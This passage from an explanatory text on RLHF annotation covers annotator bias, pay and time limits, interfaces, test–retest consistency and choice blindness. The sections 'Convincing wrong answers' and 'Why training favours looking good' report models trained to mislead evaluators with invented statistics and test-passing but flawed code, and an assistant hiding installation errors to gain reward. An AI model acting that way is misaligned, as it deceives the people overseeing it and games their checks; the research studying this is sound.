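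Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when a response was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers, who checked carefully, found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings may be biased, but it is hard to explain these opposite results by bias.

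Ratings of overall quality correlated more strongly with assertiveness (0.68) than with complexity of language (0.53). The first correlation doesn't show that people liked responses because they were assertive, since good answers may also sound more confident.

In an earlier experiment on 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other error they studied. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take more effort to find. Crowdworkers agreed closely about whether a response was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less about whether it was factually wrong (0.64).

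Hosking and colleagues also included some responses that belonged to a different prompt. For example, a recipe for sloe gin might appear under a question about mending a bicycle. The recipe would be irrelevant but just as accurate. Crowdworkers still marked such responses as containing more factual errors. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of a response, which then influences all their ratings of it. If so, asking about helpfulness, honesty and safety separately, as some developers do, won't always produce independent judgements.

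Early evidence also suggests that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same level of rated quality. But the two models differed in many other ways, so RLHF may not explain the difference.

### Minutes and money

An annotator who can't check an answer has to judge it mostly by how it looks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. A language model had argued for one of the answers. The passage was roughly 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

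The evaluators used the full three minutes and got 41% to 43% of the questions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The questions were answerable, since groups of three to five people with no time limit had produced the official answers. But Wen and colleagues didn't test any of their own evaluators without a time limit, so we don't know how many of the errors it caused.

Pay can also set an unstated time limit. The project behind *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) aimed to pay $12 an hour and offered $1.20 to $2.00 per task, which allows six to ten minutes. Someone who spends 20 minutes checking a fact on a $2.00 task earns half the intended wage.

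Wen and colleagues tried to pay for accuracy instead. An evaluator earned $3.00 for a correct judgement about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a second task, where people had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct, the payment also depended on how confident they said they were:

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $9 | $1 |
| 75% sure | $4 | $2 |
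| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Someone with no idea whether the program works has a 50% chance of being right. On average, she would earn $5 by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming to be 75% sure and $2 by saying she is unsure. Always claiming to be certain would earn her the most, so the payment rule can change what she reports without changing what she thinks. The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" and warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.

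Paying for accuracy also requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for a pair like the one about "per capita". A developer could pay annotators for agreeing with one another, but that would give them a reason to guess what other people like instead of saying what they like. These projects don't show whether higher pay produces better comparisons, because they paid different rates for different work.

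### Comparing claim by claim

If people struggle to compare long responses in the time they have, a better screen might help. Shi and colleagues built an interface, DxHF, that uses GPT-4 to split each response into short claims. The first answer about "per capita" would become something like "Per capita means 'per person'" and "Income per capita is total income divided by population". The interface lists the claims from the two responses side by side and draws lines between similar ones. Claims that a second model rates as less relevant to the question appear in paler grey. The annotator can still read the original responses.

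The researchers tested DxHF on 160 people, each of whom judged five pairs with it and five with an ordinary side-by-side view. Their choices matched those in Anthropic's dataset 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.029), or about one extra match for every 20 pairs. Judgements took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. After the researchers excluded people who were fully certain, the improvement among the remaining 138 was 6.4 percentage points.

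Shi and colleagues call this figure accuracy, but it measures agreement with earlier annotators' choices. Those choices are an unreliable standard, since participants in Wu's experiment matched Anthropic's labels only 56.1% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers and annotators had agreed on about 63% of comparisons. DxHF may have helped people notice what the original annotators noticed, or it may have made everyone pay attention to the same things. The DxHF study also used only ten pairs, so other pairs could give a quite different result.

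A follow-up with 36 people removed one feature at a time. People made 108 judgements with each version. The number that matched the dataset was 72 with the full interface, 71 without the lines between claims and 68 without the grey shading. People rated the full version most useful, but differences of one and four judgements are far too small to show which feature helps.

DxHF is meant for factual and practical questions. Shi and colleagues say it doesn't suit judgements about coherence, tone or style, which depend on the whole text. One participant warned that it is easy to analyse the claims without reading the response. If Lambert is right that annotators now mostly judge qualities such as tone and style, DxHF would help least with much of their work.

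The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than ten seconds on a response, treating speed as a sign of carelessness. Kaufmann and colleagues took a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference. Either can be true, depending on the annotator, so a developer who removes all the fast answers will lose some of the strongest preferences along with the careless answers.

### Changing the rule people choose by

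While DxHF changes what annotators notice, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose based on what they notice. They used a simple game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values, then compared short stretches of driving.

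Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination, and each stretch lasts three moves. On the direct route, it collects no coins and ends three moves away. On the coin route, it collects two coins and ends nine moves away. The coin route scores higher during the stretch, −1 against −3, so an annotator who counts only those points prefers it. An annotator who considers the whole journey prefers the direct route, because it can still finish with 44 points, while the coin route can finish with at most 40.

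The first rule is called partial return, and most RLHF researchers assume that people follow it. The second is called regret, because it measures how many points a stretch loses compared with the best possible driving. The direct route has a regret of 0 and the coin route a regret of 4.

In the first experiment, with about 40 people in each group, the screen displayed either the partial return or the regret of each stretch. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but their choices moved significantly towards the rule that matched the numbers shown. In the second experiment, with ten people in each group, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it. With either rule, this training also moved participants' choices towards the rule they were taught.

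However, following the assumed rule more closely didn't always produce a better reward function. Choices from people trained in regret led to good driving more often, but choices from people trained in partial return led to worse driving than those from people with no special training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse driving to choices based on partial return failing to identify the right reward function.

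They then taught people a rule in the driving game and tested them in a new game about a spaceship. People who had learned partial return still followed it, but training in regret had no clear effect. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game was tiring, and people in that group did report more trouble concentrating and following the rule. But they might have reported the same trouble if the task was too hard. Untrained participants also chose roughly according to regret, which left less room for training to improve the results. A developer who wanted to measure fatigue could show the same pairs early in some sessions and late in others, and check whether the later answers were less consistent.

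The question is the easiest thing to change. With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, although it should have encouraged people to think about regret.

In one version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the question moved their choices significantly towards regret, a measure of how good the decision was regardless of luck. So the wording of a question can change people's answers in ways its designers don't expect.

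Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the distinction between these rules mostly disappears for single chatbot responses. It matters more when an annotator judges one part of a long task, such as the first hour of an AI system's work on a program.

### Measuring a preference or dictating it

The players of the driving game knew exactly what every coin and move was worth, so teaching them a rule didn't change what they valued. An annotator who judges a chatbot isn't given point values like these. If the question about "per capita" were "Which response would help the user more with an economics exercise?", more people would probably pick the one with the calculation. If it were "Which response is more memorable?", more would pick the one with the Latin. A developer is entitled to decide which of these matters, but the resulting choices don't show that annotators themselves prefer calculations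 to Latin.

A good interface shows the annotator facts she would want to know about the responses, such as that a link is broken, and leaves her free to decide that they don't matter. Displaying the score of each path influences her choice much more strongly. If the developer can already calculate the scores, an annotator who clicks on the higher one adds no information.

The grey shading in DxHF is harder to classify because it saves reading time but also shows annotators a model's estimate of which claims matter. A developer could test whether the shading influences people's choices by shading different claims for different people at random and checking whether their choices follow the shading.

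Telling annotators what the data is for can also change what their choices show. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train an AI system, because they wanted it to learn certain norms. For example, an annotator who enjoys a sarcastic reply may reject it because she doesn't want a chatbot to be sarcastic to other people.

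### Convincing wrong answers

None of these changes to the screen helps much if the annotator can't tell whether a response is true. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether RLHF would take advantage of this. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about passages and one to write programs, and had people judge the outputs before and after training. The models became more convincing without becoming noticeably more accurate:

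| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Lack of effort doesn't explain why people did worse. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program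 passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to spot.

Later work has weakened what looked at the time like strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task weren't given the passage, so their scores could reflect whether an argument sounded right but not whether it was. The language model was given only the beginning of each passage during training. Using GPT-4o, the critics estimated that this wasn't enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. It isn't surprising that a model trained this way learned to be persuasive, since it couldn't learn to answer correctly.

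Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table with a newer language model, full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model's reward no longer rose while its accuracy fell. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so being able to see the full passage made a large difference.

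Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was intentional, because human evaluators also have to work with incomplete information. That is reasonable to study, but their paper doesn't mention it, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. The critics tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the experiment with people. They also found a less serious flaw in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

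People did accept more of the wrong answers, so the human results still show what can happen when a model is rewarded for being convincing and can't succeed by being correct. It is much less clear how often this happens in normal training.

### Why training favours looking good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show mathematically how the same problem can arise even if annotators are consistent and the developer has unlimited data. The annotator sees only part of what an AI system did and has to guess the rest. Training then rewards how good its actions look to her:

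G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

Here s is everything that happened, O(s) is the part the annotator sees, and G is how good the outcome really was. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability she gives to each possible sequence of events s′ after seeing that part. G_obs is her estimate of how good the outcome was, averaged over those possible sequences. If she chooses between two outcomes according to a Bradley–Terry model based on these estimates, a standard reward model will learn G_obs instead of G.

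In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software for a user and can hide error messages. To see how this works, suppose that a successful installation is worth 10 and a failure with a visible error is worth 0. A failure with a hidden error is worth −2, because the user will discover it later and find it harder to fix. When the annotator sees no error, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked and a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure. Her estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6:

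| What happened | True value | Value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Success, with a short log | 10 | 7.6 |
| Failure, with the error visible | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, with the error hidden | −2 | 7.6 |
| Success, with a long log that proves it | 9 | 9 |

When the assistant can't install the software, it earns 7.6 for hiding the error and 0 for admitting it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The last row shows a different problem, which they call overjustification. The long log wastes some of the user's time, so its true value is only 9. But it removes the annotator's doubt, so training will favour it over the short log, which would be better for the user.

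They prove that if the annotator always sees the same thing when the same events occur, a system that is optimal under this reward but not under the true one must show at least one of these problems. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because every careful annotator makes the same mistake. In the earlier examples, noise pushed choices in both directions, so a large dataset could average it out.

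If a suspicious annotator thought there was only a 10% chance that a log with no errors meant success, she would value it at −0.8, and the assistant would do better by showing its failures. But she would also give the same value to a real success with a short log, so the assistant would gain even more by producing a long one.

In principle, a developer who knew exactly what annotators believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that the annotators' choices would then sometimes be enough to recover the true values, apart from a constant. In other cases, different sets of values fit the choices equally well, however much data the developer collects. Small experiments suggest that modelling the annotator's limited view can improve results. The hard part in practice would be finding out what each annotator believes about things she can't see.

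### Help with checking

Annotators can catch more mistakes if they have ways to check the responses, but only the kinds of mistakes they look for. Anthropic's annotators could have found out which of the links they liked were broken by clicking on them. The evaluators in the programming experiment could run the code, and in a pilot they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. But the model had been trained with a reward for passing simple tests, so its mistakes were often in things those tests didn't cover. Since every evaluator could run the code, the experiment doesn't show how much worse they would have done otherwise.

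More careful or more expert annotators should also help, and the researchers who checked facts for Hosking and colleagues did find errors that crowdworkers had missed. But some errors are hard to agree on even when the evidence is available. For *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, annotators who had passed a qualification test looked for factual errors in summaries. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56 for claims that had no basis in the source text, such as an invented prize, but only 0.19 for claims that misrepresented something in the source, such as giving a real prize to the wrong person.

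AI systems can do some of the checking by writing tests, criticising a response or arguing against each other in front of the annotator. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, where people need it most. DxHF measured a gain of 4.7 percentage points from AI assistance, for 18 extra seconds, but the gain was in agreement with other people's choices. A written critique can show the annotator where to look, but if she can't verify the critique either, she has to decide whether to trust a second confident text.

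Wen and colleagues tried automatic detection with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from the RLHF experiment. Other researchers had used a similar probe to detect, almost perfectly, when a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs was doing so.

Asking more people doesn't solve the problem if none of them can check. Suppose annotators who miss a hidden error prefer the flawed response to a sound one 70% of the time. If a developer asks three of them independently and goes with the majority, the flawed response wins 78% of the time. With one annotator per comparison, the sound response wins more often than not once more than about 29% of annotators find the error and always pick the sound response, while the rest choose as before. If only 20% find it, the sound response wins 44% of the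 time, and the reward model still learns the wrong preference. At 40%, it wins 58% of the time, which gives it a lead of only 0.32 in score, about what a slightly better-written answer might have.

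## How stable one annotator's judgements are

An annotator may notice everything that matters in two responses and still choose A on Monday and B on Thursday. To find out how often her choice changes, a researcher has to show her the same pairs again. The share of repeated pairs on which she makes the same choice is her test–retest agreement. High agreement doesn't show that her choices are right, because an annotator who misses an error may prefer the flawed response every time.

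Researchers report inter-annotator agreement much more often than one annotator's consistency with herself, because they can calculate it whenever two people have judged some of the same pairs. But how often different people give the same answer doesn't show whether each of them is consistent. Two annotators who interpret "helpful" differently could each repeat their own answers every time and still never agree with each other. If both tossed a coin instead, they would agree half the time, but each would also repeat her own earlier answers only half the time.

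### How often two people agree

In Anthropic's 2022 project, researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. The researchers called this poor. They had chosen their regular annotators for the quality of their conversations, without screening them for agreement. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time.

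More recent figures are similar. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons of long reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time.

As in Safe RLHF, these percentages look better than they are because some of the agreement is due to chance. Kappa corrects for this:

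κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When there are two answers and annotators use them equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is twice the observed agreement minus one:

| Who compared responses | Raw agreement | Kappa, if chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and annotators | 63% | 0.26 |
| InstructGPT's training annotators | 73% | 0.45 |
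| InstructGPT's separate group | 77% | 0.55 |
| Experts on AI-written reports | 71.4% | 0.43 |

The experts' published Fleiss' kappa is 0.428, which matches this calculation. It is higher for reports on law and regulation (0.503) than for reports on the arts (0.348).

Chance agreement depends on which answers are available and how often annotators choose each one. If annotators can also call a tie, and they choose A 40% of the time, B 40% and a tie 20%, two people answering at random at those rates agree only 36% of the time. Raw agreement of 63% then gives a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.26 for two equally likely answers. When one answer dominates, chance agreement rises, so the same raw agreement gives a lower kappa. For example, if 95% of a dataset is harmless, two people who each label a random 5% of it harmful will agree more than 90% of the time.

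An extreme case appears in *PairPref* (2026), where two people checked 200 pairs of test material. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so their raw agreement was 99.5% and their kappa was 0. Kappa was 0 because their agreement would have been 99.5% whichever pair the second person rejected. With only one rejection, the data can't show whether the two would recognise the same faulty pairs, so the low kappa doesn't mean they did a bad job.

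A group's average judgement can also be very stable when its members' judgements are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) repeatedly split people's judgements about advertising in chatbot responses into random halves. Overall preferences in the two halves had a reliability of 0.975 when the adverts were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't. But averaging removes a lot of noise. Even if two single answers about the same item correlated at only 0.1, the averages of two sets of about 350 answers would correlate at 0.975.

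### The same pairs three days later

Direct retests of annotators are hard to find, because standard preference datasets rarely include two judgements of the same response by the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. The same AI model wrote both answers, but it had access to facts about the person, such as their job or recent events in their life, for only one of them. Participants could call either answer much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same.

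Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the stored pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers:

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People were judging answers to their own questions, and they still failed to repeat almost a third of their preferences.

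The retest is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable than weak ones, though this is plausible. Even if they were equally stable, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six. The researchers relied on this difference when they tested their reward model only on "much better" judgements, which left 291 of the 673 preferences in their main data.

### From repeated answers to a flip rate

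Suppose an annotator has a usual answer for each pair and departs from it with the same probability, e, every time she is asked. Her two answers match if she gives her usual answer twice or departs from it twice:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 0.68 gives a flip rate of 0.2, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The flip rate is lower than the 32% of answers that changed because a flip in either of the two answers can cause a mismatch. By the earlier information formula for forced choices, a flip rate of 0.2 means that each choice carries at most 0.28 bits about the annotator's usual answer. The "much better" judgements alone would give a flip rate of 0.15 and at most 0.38 bits, and the "slightly better" ones a flip rate of 0.29 and at most 0.13 bits.

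With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 57% to 77%, so the flip rate could be between 0.13 and 0.32. The uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests, because all the comparisons came from ten people and one unusually inconsistent person could have changed the result.

The tie option matters just as much, because all 75 first answers named a winner, so anyone who said "about the same" on the repeat counted as having changed her mind. Ties made up 18% of judgements in the main study. If ties were equally common on the repeat, about 13 of the 24 changes would be ties and 11 would be switches from one winner to the other. Among the repeats that named a winner, agreement would be 82% and the flip rate about 0.1.

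Other features of the retest make people look more consistent than they might be in ordinary annotation. An AI model had selected pairs whose responses differed substantially. The repeats also contained a larger share of strong preferences than the main data (61% against 43%), and with the main data's mix, agreement would have been about 65%. Some participants may have remembered their first choices. A retest also counts a stable habit as consistency, so someone who always clicked the left button would score 100% if the responses stayed in the same places.

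Finally, different pairs may have different flip rates. Agreement would also be 68% if people were completely sure about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%. A developer who knew which pairs people were sure about could keep those and discard the rest. If every pair had a flip rate of 0.2, discarding pairs would gain the developer nothing. Developers can't distinguish these cases with two answers per pair, but they could with five or ten.

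By the same arithmetic, a reward model can agree with an individual expert more often than two experts agree with each other, because two experts disagree when only one of them departs from the usual answer. The study of expert comparisons of AI-written reports makes the common mistake of treating its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. If all the experts share the same usual answer for each pair and depart from it equally often, 71.4% agreement implies a flip rate of 0.17. A model that always predicted the usual answer would then match an individual expert 83% of the time. The study's own model reached 65.7%, so it may have had more room to improve than the researchers thought.

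At Anthropic, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. It was trained only on the annotators' choices, but using many of them averaged out some of the annotators' inconsistency.

### Steadier answers to a different question

People were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which asked them how similar two responses were rather than which was better. Eight annotators scored pairs from 1 to 5, and each of the 90 main pairs had three annotators. They rated overall similarity first, then similarity of meaning and of form a day later. In each round, each annotator saw three pairs again with the responses in reverse order, after at least 12 other items.

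| Question | Same score on the repeat | Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.37 |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.33 |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.61 |

Sixteen of the 24 scores (67%) were the same the second time, and the other eight moved by one point. That rate is almost the same as the 68% in the preference retest, but matching one of five scores exactly is much harder than picking the same side again.

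The repeats came within one session instead of three days later, so annotators had less time to forget their scores or change their minds. The percentages are also very uncertain, with 24 repeats per question. These results therefore don't show that similarity is easier to judge consistently than quality. To isolate the effect of the question, a researcher would need to ask both questions about the same pairs after the same delay.

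Annotators repeated their own scores most often when rating meaning, which was also where they agreed with one another least. Each person seems to have had a fairly steady idea of what counts as two texts saying the same thing, but these ideas differed from person to person.

### Answers without a settled opinion

Measuring a flip rate assumes that the annotator has a usual answer. Ghafouri and colleagues question this, starting from research on opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion. People without an opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and such an answer is called a non-attitude. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results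 dramatically.

In other cases, people form a view while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. For example, he and Lichtenstein found that people would choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. A constructed preference can be sincere and based on good reasons, but the answer may change if different reasons come to mind next week.

Ghafouri and colleagues therefore sort annotators' answers into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with AI models and rated the replies from 1 to 100. In each row, one person gave the different scores to an identical reply:

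| Kind of answer | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
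| Genuine preference, not yet settled | Agreement with a user's statement about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

An annotator could find the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another. It's harder to explain why the same greeting got both 10 and 100, but ratings can depend on the other replies on the screen. PRISM's users often rated several models' replies to their opening message, so a greeting might have seemed fine next to a clumsy one but cold next to a friendlier one.

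### How common are inconsistent ratings?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

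Both counts include differences that a perfectly consistent annotator could produce. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had the same response. In the other cases, the annotator may have thought one response was better.

In PluriHarms, more than half of the 673 pairs combined prompts that the researchers expected people to rate differently. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records grades, and the second asked about a wider range of students' personal details. According to the detailed results, the annotator rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases, as expected. These sensible answers make up about 44% of the 240 answers counted as "inconsistent".

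The best evidence from PluriHarms comes from three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent. Annotators' ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases (16.7%). One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average rating also fell from 79.6 for the first wording to 64.7 for the second, so the wording influenced the group as a whole. However, some annotators may have seen a difference between the paired prompts that the researcher didn't.

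The paper reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, much higher than the pooled rate. The two can differ because annotators with more pairs count for more in the pooled rate. For example, if one annotator is inconsistent on 10 of 100 pairs and two others are each inconsistent on 3 of 5, the pooled rate is 16 out of 110, or 14.5%, while the median annotator's rate is 60%.

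In PRISM, though, the two figures probably come from different sets of pairs. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, close to the 56.4%. The check matched pairs by prompt, so it probably includes many cases where someone rated different models' replies to one message. Those ratings should differ when the replies differ in quality, for example 80 for a good reply and 40 for a bad one. In PluriHarms, almost everyone rated the same seven pairs of prompts, and the pooled and median rates are nearly equal (35.7% and 36.7%).

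Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator gave the same response, to the same prompt and from the same model, two scores at least 15 points apart. They counted 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These proportions don't apply to annotations in general, because the sample leaves out everyone who gave the same response similar scores both times.

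The classification also depends on which preferences the researchers consider plausible. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar messages as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that an extreme non-attitude can look the same as a very unstable constructed preference.

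All of these results concern ratings rather than choices. Someone who rates a reply 87 one day and 54 another may have become stricter about everything, and might still prefer that reply to the same alternative on both days. A forced choice would not show that change, or that someone who rated both responses 50 was indifferent.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. This sounds like the effect of removing people who contradict themselves, but the filter used a different measure. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers calculated:

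inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of her ratings chosen at random

A value near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall. Most annotators averaged below 1, so they weren't answering at random.

The inconsistency score may penalise annotators who make distinctions within a theme. An annotator who rates mild prompts about self-harm at 10 and dangerous ones at 95 could get a high score, even if she would repeat every rating exactly next month. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 100, without reading past the topic, would score zero.

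The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and isn't just random noise. That could be true, but strict annotators may look consistent partly because someone who rates everything in a theme as very harmful has little room to vary within it.

The size of the filter's effect is also unclear. In the simulation, the researchers drew five annotators at a time and took the majority verdict on each of PluriHarms's 150 prompts. Removing the less consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or about 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together, the two counts come to 18.7% of prompts, which is close to the reported 18.6%. Either way, changing the annotators changes some verdicts, but this doesn't show that the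 new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it's an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Is it only carelessness or noise?

The simplest alternative explanation for inconsistent choices is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and that these inconsistencies depend on the wording and content of the prompt. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that carelessness explains everything, but someone who passes an occasional check can still lapse on a particular item. Attention may also depend on content, if people skim greetings for example.

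Another objection is that existing statistical methods can handle inconsistency, for example by giving each annotator her own noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. But they argue that a model with more noise parameters would still treat an answer from someone with no opinion as a very noisy preference. It would also miss changes that depend on the question's wording, which don't average out if everyone sees the same wording. They agree that nobody yet knows how much these problems affect finished models.

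Repeating items is a cheap way to check the whole dataset, though developers may also object to paying for the same comparison twice. The proposed minimum is to repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each one reappears. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Checking individual annotators takes more repeats. The paper suggests at least 15 to 20 per person, but if an annotator makes the same choice on 68% of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 84%. That range includes both someone choosing at random and someone with a flip rate below 0.1. In the paper's example, each annotator judges 2,000 items, so repeating 5% of them would provide 100 repeats and narrow the interval to roughly 58% to 76%.

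### People who didn't notice a swapped choice

Wu tested more directly how well annotators understood their own choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, Wu showed them the response they had picked on a new page and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, Wu showed them the other response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

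Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the one they had rejected. People did not notice about 87% of these swaps.

One participant in Wu's study chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and picked the one that mentioned a link between Venus and the devil. The page then displayed the other explanation, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

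It's tempting to conclude that the original choices were arbitrary, but the explanations people gave suggest otherwise:

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In more than a third of the trials, people missed or ignored the swap but still described the response they had originally picked, rather than the one now on the screen. One wrote that it gave more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true only of the original choice. These participants had apparently remembered their reasons and failed to check them against the text in front of them. AI raters did the initial sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the pattern is hard to explain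 if the choices had no basis.

To report a swap, a participant had to remember which response she had chosen and be willing to say that the page was wrong. The page showed only one response, without its label or the alternative, so she had little to help her remember. Nine participants described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards even though they hadn't objected to any of their swaps. Some may have worked it out only later, while others may have noticed at the time and decided that it wasn't their job to complain.

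An annotator can forget a choice and still have a stable preference. The annotator who picked the calculation for "per capita" might not notice when a later page shows the Latin instead, yet still pick the calculation if she saw both responses again. Wu would have had to repeat the comparisons to find out, and the paper lists test–retest stability as future work. The 42 cases in which an annotator gave reasons for the swapped response are better evidence that people invent explanations than that they invent preferences.

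The experiment also doesn't show that normal datasets contain swapped labels, since an ordinary interface records the annotator's choice and nobody swaps it afterwards. The more realistic danger is that her explanation affects what she chooses next. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face or political opinion later moved towards it. If an interface displayed the wrong response by accident, the annotator might defend it and then look for the same qualities in the next pair.

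### What wrong labels do to a reward model

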